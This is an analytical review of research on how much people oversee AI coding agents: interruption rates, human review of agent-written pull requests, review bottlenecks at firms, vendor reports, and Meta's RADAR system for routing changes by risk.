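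The threshold also allows for human involvement in the other 11.9%. A change can count as fully autonomous after two human instructions, and a colleague may still review it before the merge. The 88% figure therefore doesn't measure how many changes people examined. It also covers only DeepMind, whereas Pichai's 75% figure for AI-written code covers all of Google.

### Runs that nobody watches

The largest gap in this evidence concerns agents that work without a user in the session. Anthropic's June study excludes these runs, although the company describes them as a substantial share of activity. If a team moves routine jobs to unattended runs and keeps difficult ones in interactive sessions, the interruption rate in the interactive sessions may rise even as people step in on a smaller share of the team's work.

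Anthropic's February study gives a partial view of these runs, using data from the interface through which other companies build agents on Claude. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. Anthropic treats both figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes registered human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also could not tell whether someone reviewed the work later. The gap is probably partly due to the impracticality of approving every step when a task has hundreds of them.

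Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), engineers at Google Cloud, describe an unattended run in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. They prepared prompts and files of rules, then left the agent to spend 11 hours looking for ways to speed up a program of about 205,000 lines. When they reviewed the results, they shipped two of its optimisations and rejected four. Session data from the run would show no interruptions or pushback, because the engineers judged the agent's work only after it had finished.

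## Which finished changes does a person review, and what do reviewers say?

Most of the evidence on how people review an agent's finished work comes from open-source projects, because they discuss and merge changes in public. Companies rarely publish records of these reviews.

Many studies use AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 changes by five coding agents, introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. Researchers usually analyze only the 33,596 changes from repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. This subset ends on 1 August 2025, and Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, count 21,799 changes in it (65%) by OpenAI's Codex. Results from the subset therefore describe older agents, mostly Codex.

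### How often a person comments

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used AIDev to study who comments on agent-written changes and whether people treat human-written ones differently. AIDev includes a sample of human-written changes chosen to resemble the agents' changes. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of these after finding that agents had written them, along with 1,127 supposedly human comments that bots had posted from ordinary user accounts. They then compared the two kinds of change within repositories that had both.

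The paper gives the mix of reviewers as a percentage of reviewed changes. Its counts also yield the shares of all changes:

| | Agent changes, all repositories | Agent changes, shared repositories | Human changes, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
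| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Across all the repositories, 61.4% of agent changes had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16%. (The paper's text says that people and AI shared the review of 40.34% of reviewed changes, but its own counts give 31.09%.)

The 61.4% figure depends heavily on the choice of repositories. In repositories with both agent and human changes, people commented on the two about equally often, and agent changes were slightly more likely to get some review. People commented on only about 10% of the 23,980 agent changes in the other repositories. Whether a person comments therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an AI wrote the code.

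Within a project, human and agent changes differ most clearly in how often people review them without AI, which happened for 16.5% of human changes and 5.7% of agent changes. When people comment on an agent's change, an AI reviewer has usually commented too.

Duma and colleagues used text-matching rules to sort the human comments into three kinds. A comment that names an agent and gives it an order, such as "fix" or "rebase", counts as steering. A command to a testing service counts as automation, and everything else counts as human review. The researchers checked 800 comments by hand and found that the rules had classified 96.5% correctly.

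| | Agent changes, all repositories | Agent changes, shared repositories | Human changes, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | 39,122 | 23,081 | 10,001 |
| Written by AI | 71.6% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Written by people | 28.4% | 27.5% | 44.1% |
| *Of people's comments:* steering an agent | 28.4% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| *Of people's comments:* automation | 7.1% | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| *Of people's comments:* human review | 64.5% | 65.5% | 93.6% |

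People took part in agent and human changes at equal rates, but they left fewer review comments on agent changes. In the shared repositories, they left 4,164 review comments on the 2,896 agent changes where they took part, or 1.4 per change, compared with 4,128 comments on 1,718 human changes, or 2.4 per change. The gap is smaller when all human comments are counted, including steering, with 2.2 per agent change and 2.6 per human change.

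Steering comments arguably should count as review. Someone who tells Copilot to fix an endless loop must first have found the loop, yet the rules would classify that comment as steering. The human review category, on the other hand, includes "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), which a person can type without reading anything. Duma and colleagues tried to separate such remarks from real criticism but gave up because the boundary was unstable.

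The share of changes without review also depends on what counts as review. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran found no review comments on 90.6% of changes in the same AIDev subset, compared with Duma and colleagues' 61.4%. Rahman and colleagues seem to have counted only inline comments, which people or bots attach to particular lines of code, and left out general discussion. Codex accounts for much of the total, with no comments on 98.2% of its changes. The share for the other four agents together works out to about three quarters.

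### Whose account the change comes from

Codex changes may attract so few comments because of the GitHub account they appear under. Copilot and Devin open changes from their own bot accounts. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, explains that changes by Codex and Claude Code, and most by Cursor, appear under the account of the developer who used the agent.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, separated AIDev's changes along these lines and added 174,567 human-written changes from the same repositories and period. They counted the changes that had received no comment or review from anyone except their creator or an AI bot. This was true of only 1.3% of changes from bot accounts. Among merged changes, it was true of 79% of agent work under a person's account and 20% of human-written work.

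A developer who opens a change in their own name may already have read the code, corrected the agent and tested the result. In Baumann and colleagues' session logs, developers pushed back in nearly half of turns, and none of that would appear in the review record. Some projects have only one active developer, so nobody else can review the change. Neither explanation proves that the developer read the code carefully, but both make 79% a poor estimate of how much code went unread.

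Gao and colleagues found that agent-assisted changes received the least attention when they came from people who had written none of the project's existing code. About 87% of those that were merged had no outside feedback, versus 23% of comparable human-written changes. Merging took just over four hours on average, versus 3.7 days for the human-written changes. It would be strange for maintainers, the people who run a project, to accept strangers' AI code so readily.

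Many of these contributors may not be strangers. Gao and colleagues measured ownership just before each project's first AI-assisted change, so anyone who joined the team later would count as an outsider. They also did not link usernames belonging to the same person. Farrag's data, which cover six groups of agents up to September 2026, suggest that insiders often submit agent work, because 38% of reviewers' comments on Codex changes concerned work by an owner, member or collaborator of the repository. Gao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people give agents the easiest jobs.

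Gao and colleagues' count for bot accounts is also hard to reconcile with Duma and colleagues' results. Gao and colleagues found that people responded to about 8,480 changes opened by bots, whereas Duma and colleagues found human participation in only 5,350 changes across all five agents. Silent approvals may explain part of the gap, because Duma and colleagues count a change without comments as unreviewed even if someone approved it. Gao and colleagues' bot detection may also have misclassified some bots as people. If silent approvals are the main cause, people looked at thousands more changes than they commented on.

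### Which changes take effort, and which fail

Some agent changes need almost no human effort. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 28.3% of agent changes almost immediately, and that these were smaller in scope than the others. Projects accepted 68.7% of the others. Sometimes a reviewer gave feedback and got no further response, which the paper calls ghosting. It gives the rate as 3.8% in one place and 10% in another, so the exact rate is uncertain.

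Merge rates also vary by type of work. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make code run faster. Larger changes were merged less often, and each failed automated check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. The number of review comments had no clear relationship with whether a change was merged.

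A rejected change is weak evidence that a reviewer caught a fault. Ehsani and colleagues drew a sample of 600 rejected agent changes and read the 562 that were still available. The most common causes were:

| Reason for rejection | Changes | Share of the 600 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human response before closure | 228 | 38% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 23% |
| Failed automated build or test | 99 | 17% |
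| Feature the project did not want | 24 | 4% |
| Incorrect code | 19 | 3% |
| Incomplete code | 15 | 2% |

Reviewers turned down only 34 changes, about 6%, because they judged the code wrong or incomplete. Automated checks caught nearly three times as many. Most rejections had to do with coordination or neglect, though the table gives only one main reason for each change, so people may have noticed faults in some of the others.

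Two other samples had similar results. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected agent changes and traced 35.7% to a visible technical failure. Another 31.2% failed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and a third had no identifiable reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined 654 rejected changes, including some by people, and found no clear reviewer feedback on 67.9%. Reviewers rejected some agent changes because they distrusted AI-generated code, a reason that did not appear for changes by people.

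Merge rates are therefore a poor measure of how much reviewing people do. Projects merged 83% of Codex changes and 43% of Copilot's, but reviewers did not necessarily find faults in the 57% of Copilot's changes that went unmerged. When a developer discards bad Codex output before opening a change, no rejection appears on GitHub, whereas Copilot's failures stay visible there under its own name.

### What reviewers comment on

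*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) gives the broadest account of what reviewers comment on. Haider and Zimmermann collected 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 agent changes in AIDev and used a language model to assign each comment to one of 12 themes. The model matched a human annotator on 79% of a test set of 571 comments.

The largest theme, with 38.5% of comments, was whether the code did the right thing. Requests to restructure or simplify code made up 14%, documentation 11.4%, style 10.3% and requests to undo something 10%. Testing accounted for a little over 5% and security for 2.9%. A comment about the payment service's two-second waiting time would belong to the theme that includes configuration and default settings, which accounted for 2.5%. These shares cannot show whether reviewers neglect configuration, because the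 study does not report how many changes altered configuration settings.

The themes also differed between rejected and merged changes. Security was the main topic in 5.6% of rejected changes that had comments, compared with 3.1% of merged ones. Documentation was the main topic in 6.4% of rejected changes and 12.5% of merged ones. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers spend time polishing a change once its logic is sound. But their method does not separate human comments from AI comments. Since AI wrote 72% of the comments Duma and colleagues counted on agent changes, the themes may partly reflect what AI reviewers look for.

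In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) classified 278,790 inline conversations by who wrote the code and who commented first. The conversations took place between 2022 and November 2025 in 300 open-source projects that used AI reviewers heavily, each with at least 100 AI-reviewed changes. AI reviewers started 56% of the conversations, almost all of them about human-written code. Only 2.3% (6,519) began with a person reviewing an agent's code.

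More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers often did this too, but they also asked about the author's intentions, discussed tests and explained how the project worked. One asked why a change removed a fake login credential from a test, and another pointed the author to an existing file to copy.

Reviewers asked fewer questions when an agent had written the code. Attempts to understand the change made up 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Zhong and colleagues separately measured comment style and found a question in about 43% of comments on human code and 23% on agent code. Instructions to the author that didn't ask a question or state a weakness made up 11.7% of comments on human code and 32.6% on agent code. This fits Duma and colleagues' finding that people spend part of the review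 steering the agent. Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent why it made a choice, or the agents' changes may be simpler.

Conversations about agent code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments. That is about one extra comment in every five conversations. More comments do not necessarily mean closer examination. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to split its work into two changes. The agent agreed, then said it could not open a new change, and much of the conversation was about what it could do.

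Zhong and colleagues also report that people's first comments led directly to a related code change in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code and 17.5% of conversations about agent code. The comparison may understate how effective reviews of agent code are, because two-thirds of those conversations continued after the person's first comments. Of the third that ended there, about half led to a code change (17.5 ÷ 33.6 = 52%), close to the rate for human-written code.

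Human reviewers can also contribute knowledge of code that the change does not touch. Farrag examined 92,042 comments from user accounts on agent changes, leaving out instructions addressed to an agent, and found that 6.5% named existing code elsewhere in the repository. Farrag's software misses many such references and produces some false matches, and correcting for both would raise the share to about 9%. In one case, an agent had edited a file without using an existing helper function from the project, and the reviewer's whole comment was an instruction to use it.

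Farrag found no robust difference in how often reviewers pointed to code outside the change for agent and human changes in the same repositories, though agents that see only part of a large codebase might be expected to need more of these pointers. For both kinds of change, reviewers mentioned outside code more often in larger repositories, perhaps because there is more existing code to mention.

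### Whose suggestions projects adopt

Reviewers on GitHub can suggest replacement code in a comment, and the author of the change can accept the code with a click. Zhong and colleagues found 25,673 of these suggestions from people and 88,011 from AI reviewers. Projects adopted 56.5% of the human suggestions and 16.6% of the AI ones. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit brought the line closer to the proposed code and that edit survived in a merged change.

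Projects adopted about 14,500 suggestions from human reviewers and 14,600 from AI reviewers. They did not adopt another 73,000 or so AI suggestions, which somebody may have had to read and dismiss. About 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started on human-written code ended with the first comment, so many AI suggestions got no visible reply.

A suggestion can be useful even if nobody adopts it. Zhong and colleagues studied 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received replies. Of these, 28.7% were wrong and 16.4% were unnecessary, but in 24% of cases the developer fixed the problem in another way. People probably reply more often to suggestions worth discussing, so these shares may not hold for suggestions that people ignored.

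Adoption does not prove that a suggestion was good. Adopted AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for adopted human suggestions. They also slightly increased the code's complexity, whereas the human suggestions slightly reduced it. These differences are small, and AI and human reviewers may have been commenting on different kinds of problem.

Nearly all of these suggestions concerned human-written code, so the gap between 56.5% and 16.6% is evidence about AI as a reviewer and gives little indication of how well people review AI-written code. It does suggest that developers who receive both AI and human comments find the AI ones a weak substitute. The topic of a suggestion also matters. Projects adopted 75.8% of the human suggestions that shared knowledge of the project, and AI reviewers made too few suggestions of this kind to measure.

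### How reviewers decide what to read

Before reviewing a change, a maintainer has to decide whether to spend time on it, and repositories rarely record that decision. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. About 78% had reviewed at least ten changes that they believed AI had largely written.

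Before reviewing an AI-written change, 66.5% of respondents want it to pass its automated tests, 56.9% want a clear description of its purpose, and 41.8% look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they apply the same criteria regardless of who wrote the change, and 13.4% leave AI-written changes until last.

The most common reason for putting off or skipping the review of a change was a vague, generic AI-written description, which 64.9% chose. About half would defer a very large change that the author had not split up, or one that altered the software's behaviour without adding tests. A change can therefore miss human review because its author prepared it badly, regardless of its risk. The payment change in the invented example would do well by these standards, since it is short, comes with a test and passes.

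Passing the tests does not fully reassure reviewers. Rahman and colleagues asked how likely respondents were to accept various changes without further explanation once the tests had passed:

| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-written | Likely to accept if AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
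| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login or security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop is for restructuring, where the author claims that the software's behavior hasn't changed and the tests may not cover every case. The difference is small for security code because reviewers want an explanation from everyone. The survey probably exaggerates the effect of AI authorship, since the question about AI-written code always followed the one about human-written code and put more emphasis on human explanation.

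Maintainers also have to deal with newcomers who submit AI output and may never return. Few respondents (12.6%) would close such a change outright if it looked like unedited AI output. More than half would first ask the contributor to show that they understood it, which makes the contributor responsible for the first check. Respondents gave much more weight to a professional reply to feedback and to evidence of testing than to an active GitHub profile.

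Reviewers may be less generous in practice than they say in a survey. Rahman and colleagues cite research on open-source projects' written AI policies, where the most common countermeasure was to close changes aggressively. They suggest that individual reviewers may prefer to give contributors a chance while overloaded projects adopt stricter rules, and acknowledge that respondents may have wanted to appear fair. The survey also cannot show how often reviewers apply their own conditions when they have a long queue.

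### What public records leave out

Duma and colleagues' method can miss a careful review that leaves no comment. If the colleague reviewing the payment change had tested it thoroughly and clicked "approve" without commenting, the method would count the change as unreviewed, yet it would count an "LGTM" typed after ten seconds as human review.

Filtering out empty comments helps with only one of these errors. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) started with 9,403 comments on accepted agent changes and kept 2,735 (29%) after removing those that were written by bots, not in English, or without useful content, such as acknowledgements and bare links. The remaining comments are better evidence that somebody examined the code, but filtering cannot detect reviews that left no comment.

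At Meta, a change usually needs a colleague's approval, while a single developer on a public project may have nobody to ask and can merge at will. Duma and colleagues' 61.4% therefore can't serve as an estimate for companies that require approval.

Open-source and company reviewers also face different pressures. An open-source maintainer can ignore code from a stranger indefinitely, as seems to have happened to many of the rejected changes. An employee generally knows who submitted the work, can discuss it outside the review tool and may have a manager waiting for it. The topics of review comments are therefore more likely to carry over to companies than the high rates of abandonment are, particularly where companies use the same AI reviewers.

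Companies could also collect evidence that outsiders lack. A review tool could record which files a person opened and for how long, and an agent's session log could show what the author checked before submitting. Companies could then link both records to later reverts and production incidents to see whether changes without review comments cause more failures than changes that people discussed.

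## What happens when code arrives faster than people can review it?

A team using coding agents can double its output of code changes without adding anyone qualified to review them. Researchers and vendors describe two outcomes. In one, reviewers keep checking, so changes wait longer and review limits how much software the team can release. In the other, reviewers approve changes after a glance, or the team merges them without review, which lets faults into live systems.

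### Slower review at 655 firms

The largest study supports the first account. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. The records combine code changes on GitHub, tasks in the project-tracking tool Jira and calendar entries. Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at adopting firms with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted agents. This staggered difference-in-differences design removes trends that affected all the firms, but it assumes that without agents, the adopters would have followed the same path as the rest. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because the time firms spent on security checks, legal approval and pilots varied widely, for reasons that probably had little to do with their growth.

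The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its main estimates:

| Measure | Effect of adopting coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Changes submitted | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
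| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Jira tasks completed | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Approval times could rise just because changes sit unread. The extra comments are better evidence that reviewers examined the code, and so is the August version's finding that a larger share of changes needed revision. Woodruff, who writes about software, had claimed two days earlier that most overloaded teams approve changes without properly reviewing them, but withdrew the claim after reading the study.

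Review labour rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so if both figures describe the same firms and period, reviewers spent about as much time on each line as before. They spent about 6% more on each change (1.434 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06). These estimates suggest a more modest response than "reading harder", which is what Woodruff now concludes the typical firm does. The much larger increase in active review time probably includes hours spent waiting for the author to reply. AI may also have written some of the extra comments, since 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, although people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

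Firms can't easily expand review by hiring. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff says this share would have been 17.2% if firms had picked reviewers at random, but the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so 17.2% may instead be the share of reviews done by people who didn't know the code. If familiarity matters as much as the 82.8% suggests, a new employee adds little review capacity until they have learned part of the codebase.

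The result on bugs is weaker than it looks. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on production incidents. Jellyfish also has a commercial interest in the subject. When it announced an early version of the study, it urged managers to look for their "actual bottlenecks", which its product helps them find. However, the company checked the manuscript only for confidential information, and Chen and Stratton drew their own conclusions.

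### Thinner review at one company

The best evidence for the second account comes from a single mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The company did not cap the use of AI tools, and by April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

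The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all changes.

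People reviewed more changes even though these percentages fell. If the shares and totals have roughly the same starting point, people reviewed 2.4 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 0.68 ÷ 0.89) and commented on 1.7 times as many. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 0.32 ÷ 0.11). The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comments, which roughly doubled.

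Reverts and follow-up fixes did not become more common. AI reviewers may have caught the problems people no longer looked for, or the reviews people stopped doing may never have caught much. Some faults may not have surfaced yet. Some people may also have read the code carefully before approving it without comment.

### What vendors report

Faros, another company that sells engineering analytics, reports more unreviewed merges across a much larger group. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Changes merged without any review, by a person or an AI, rose by 31.3%.

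Faros doesn't give the starting level, so the figure could mean a rise from 2% of changes to 2.6% or from 40% to 52.5%. The figure may also describe the number of unreviewed changes instead of their share, in which case part of the rise would come from the 16.2% increase in merged changes per developer.

The same dataset also supports the first account. Median time in review rose by 441.5%, and comments per change rose by 25%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 91% rise in review time that Faros found in 2025, but the two datasets cover different groups of companies, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

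Faros also reports that monthly production incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per merged change by 242.7%. Both figures can be true of the same teams only if merged changes fell by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 ≈ 0.46), but Faros says merges per developer increased. The figures may come from different teams, or averaging percentage changes may have inflated the per-change figure.

The Faros analysis has other weaknesses. It had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed low, and it reported only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, leaving out any that stayed flat. Faros also sells tools for monitoring the problems it describes.

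Survey answers are also mixed. LeadDev, which runs conferences for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written, and 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers (47 + 82 − 100). Many organisations therefore have agents check their own work in addition to human review.

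Manual review can still be shallow. About 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change fitted the system's design and how far its effects might spread. Thirty-eight percent said review had slowed since their organisation adopted AI, while 25% said it had sped up.

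CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey. It benefits if companies believe that people can't keep up and that an agent shouldn't be the only check on its own work. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, has a similar interest in its own survey's finding that only 48% of more than 1,100 developers said they always verify AI-written code before committing it. Both surveys relied on self-reports and didn't measure how people checked code.

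### Why the measurements disagree

The two accounts rely partly on different measures. Average approval time includes only changes that somebody approved, so changes that skip review do not affect it. Suppose a team used to review all of its 100 weekly changes, taking an average of four hours each. It now produces 200, reviews 120 of them in an average of eight hours each and merges the other 80 unread. Its average review time has doubled, which fits the first account, and 40% of its changes now go unreviewed, which fits the second.

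Average comment counts can be similarly misleading. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average number of human comments per change rose after the chief technology officer set the target, even though the share of changes with a commented review nearly halved. A few long discussions can raise the average while most changes get no comments. The 38.6% rise in comments across the 655 firms therefore doesn't rule out that some changes got less review. The share of changes that no person reviewed, before and after each firm adopted agents, would be a better test.

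The samples also differ, above all in how much the number of changes grew. The average firm in Chen and Stratton's study had about 36% more changes to review and moved enough labour into review to cover them. The company in He and colleagues' study had 210% more changes and only 50% more reviewers. That company also measured progress by the number of merged changes, which gave engineers a reason to approve them quickly. Moderate growth may therefore slow review down, while very fast growth reduces how much review each change gets. This explanation would be wrong if the fastest-growing firms in the Jellyfish data reviewed as large a share of their changes as the others did.

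A company can also choose to let some changes merge without review, as Meta does, so a count of unreviewed merges does not show whether they result from policy or neglect.

Reviews in public projects may be getting thinner for reasons largely unrelated to agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) studied 669 developers in 103 public repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. However, the reviews of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the decline to wider trends. Some of the comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace, in which case the study would understate AI's effect. The study by He et al. had no comparison company, so a wider trend could also explain part of the thinning it found.

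Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that 44.3% of the 230 agent changes merged in the more established public repositories in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. Without an earlier figure for the same projects, these numbers can't show whether review has declined.

Teams can also leave the extra changes unmerged. In *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026), a maintainer of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, reports that both regular and new contributors were submitting many more changes, but merges had not kept pace. The maintainer suspected that many of the submissions were poor and that the project had already been short of reviewers.

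Something similar may happen inside companies. In *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, Lines reports a claim by LinearB, another analytics vendor, that AI-assisted changes merge at less than half the rate of human-written ones. He and his colleagues found no such gap at their own company after controlling for author, month and size. However, their company rewards merged changes, so it is perhaps the least likely place to find a gap.

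### From code written to software released

If human work limits output, the gains from AI should shrink between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. They avoided matches from the same year because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

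Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised lines of code to 17.3 times their earlier level, submitted changes to 2.5 times, the number of projects a developer worked on to 1.5 times, and releases (packaged versions of the software) to 1.3 times. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741%, submitted changes by 65% and releases by 20%.

Most of the drop in the gain happens before a colleague would review the code. The gain falls by a factor of about seven between writing code and submitting a change (17.3 ÷ 2.5), and by a factor of about two between submission and release (2.5 ÷ 1.3). Review of finished changes can explain only part of the second drop. The first may reflect developers checking and discarding the agent's work, or agents using more lines to do the same job. The comparison is rough because the release figure covers only developers who had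 published a release shortly before adopting the tool, a much smaller group.

Product decisions, legal compliance and infrastructure can also delay a release, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. Releasing more software doesn't necessarily lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose across four online marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

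Demirer and colleagues disclose that Demirer and Musolff are paid consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. That interest would more naturally bias them towards reporting a large effect on releases than the small one they found.

### Ten times the AI output

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. How much of a gain remains depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a producer would change the ratio of the two inputs if their relative price changed by 1%. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like a car body and its wheels. They find that an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort fits their results, which means that people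 are hard to replace with more code.

In the constant-elasticity formula, a stage's output Y depends on AI output X and human effort H:

Y = [a·Xʳ + (1 − a)·Hʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and a is the weight on AI output. An elasticity of 0.25 gives r = −3. Suppose that the weights are equal (a = 0.5) and that X, H and Y all start at 1. If AI output grows tenfold while human effort stays fixed, then:

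Y = [0.5 × 10⁻³ + 0.5 × 1⁻³]^(−1/3) = 0.5005^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

The total rises by about 26%. Because r is negative, a large X adds almost nothing to the sum in the brackets, and the scarcer input largely determines the result. With unlimited AI output, the first term disappears and Y reaches its ceiling of 0.5^(−1/3), also about 1.26. Doubling AI output raises the total by 21%, so a further fivefold increase adds only about five percentage points.

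The table shows how much the elasticity matters, again with equal weights and fixed human effort:

| Elasticity | AI output doubles | AI output grows tenfold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | None |

Extra human effort becomes much more valuable once AI output is plentiful. With an elasticity of 0.25 and ten times the AI output, doubling human effort raises the total from 1.26 to 2.51. The 26% gain from AI output alone also depends on the equal weights assumed in this example. If AI output had a weight of 0.9, the total could rise to at most 2.15 without more human effort.

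In the model, unreviewed AI output counts for nothing unless AI output needs no review at all. This rules out reviewers approving changes without reading them, so the model can't show whether they would do that or slow down. A real company can merge and release unread code, which raises its measured output immediately and may cause production incidents later.

Companies have a strong incentive to speed up review. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Five-year projections are fragile, but the gap between these two is large. Woodruff worries that a company could shorten approval times either by making changes easier to understand or by lowering its standards, and that both would look the same on a manager's dashboard.

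AI reviewers are the obvious way to add capacity. According to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, an agent already takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub. It is less clear that AI review reduces the load on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large multinational software company. Developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of changes. This could hide a benefit, because overloaded teams have the most reason to adopt AI review. Developers found AI review more useful when the company gave people time and support for reviewing, when authors checked more of their own work before submitting a change, and when reviewers concentrated on the concerns that mattered most.

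## How do organisations decide which changes a person must see?

An organisation that cannot review every change carefully can let reviewers choose what to skip, or it can decide in advance. Risk routing means using rules or a predictive model to decide which changes or actions a person must see. Few organisations seem to have settled how to do this. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, only 14% of respondents said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

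The most detailed public account of a routing system is the May 2026 paper by Adams and colleagues on RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Meta uses to approve and merge low-risk changes without a human reviewer.

### Why Meta built RADAR

Over the previous year, the average change that a person merged at Meta grew 105.9% in significant lines of code. Monthly changes per developer rose 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that rise to coding agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer produced about 3.1 times as much code as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51).

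At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Other firms have also seen reviews slow down after adopting agents. Meta responded by taking some changes out of the review queue.

### From source to merge

RADAR first classifies a change by its source. Some changes come from codemods, which are programs that make one type of edit across many files. If a codemod follows fixed rules, engineers vet it once, and its changes skip the risk score and the AI review. If a language model writes the codemod's edits, each change must pass those checks individually.

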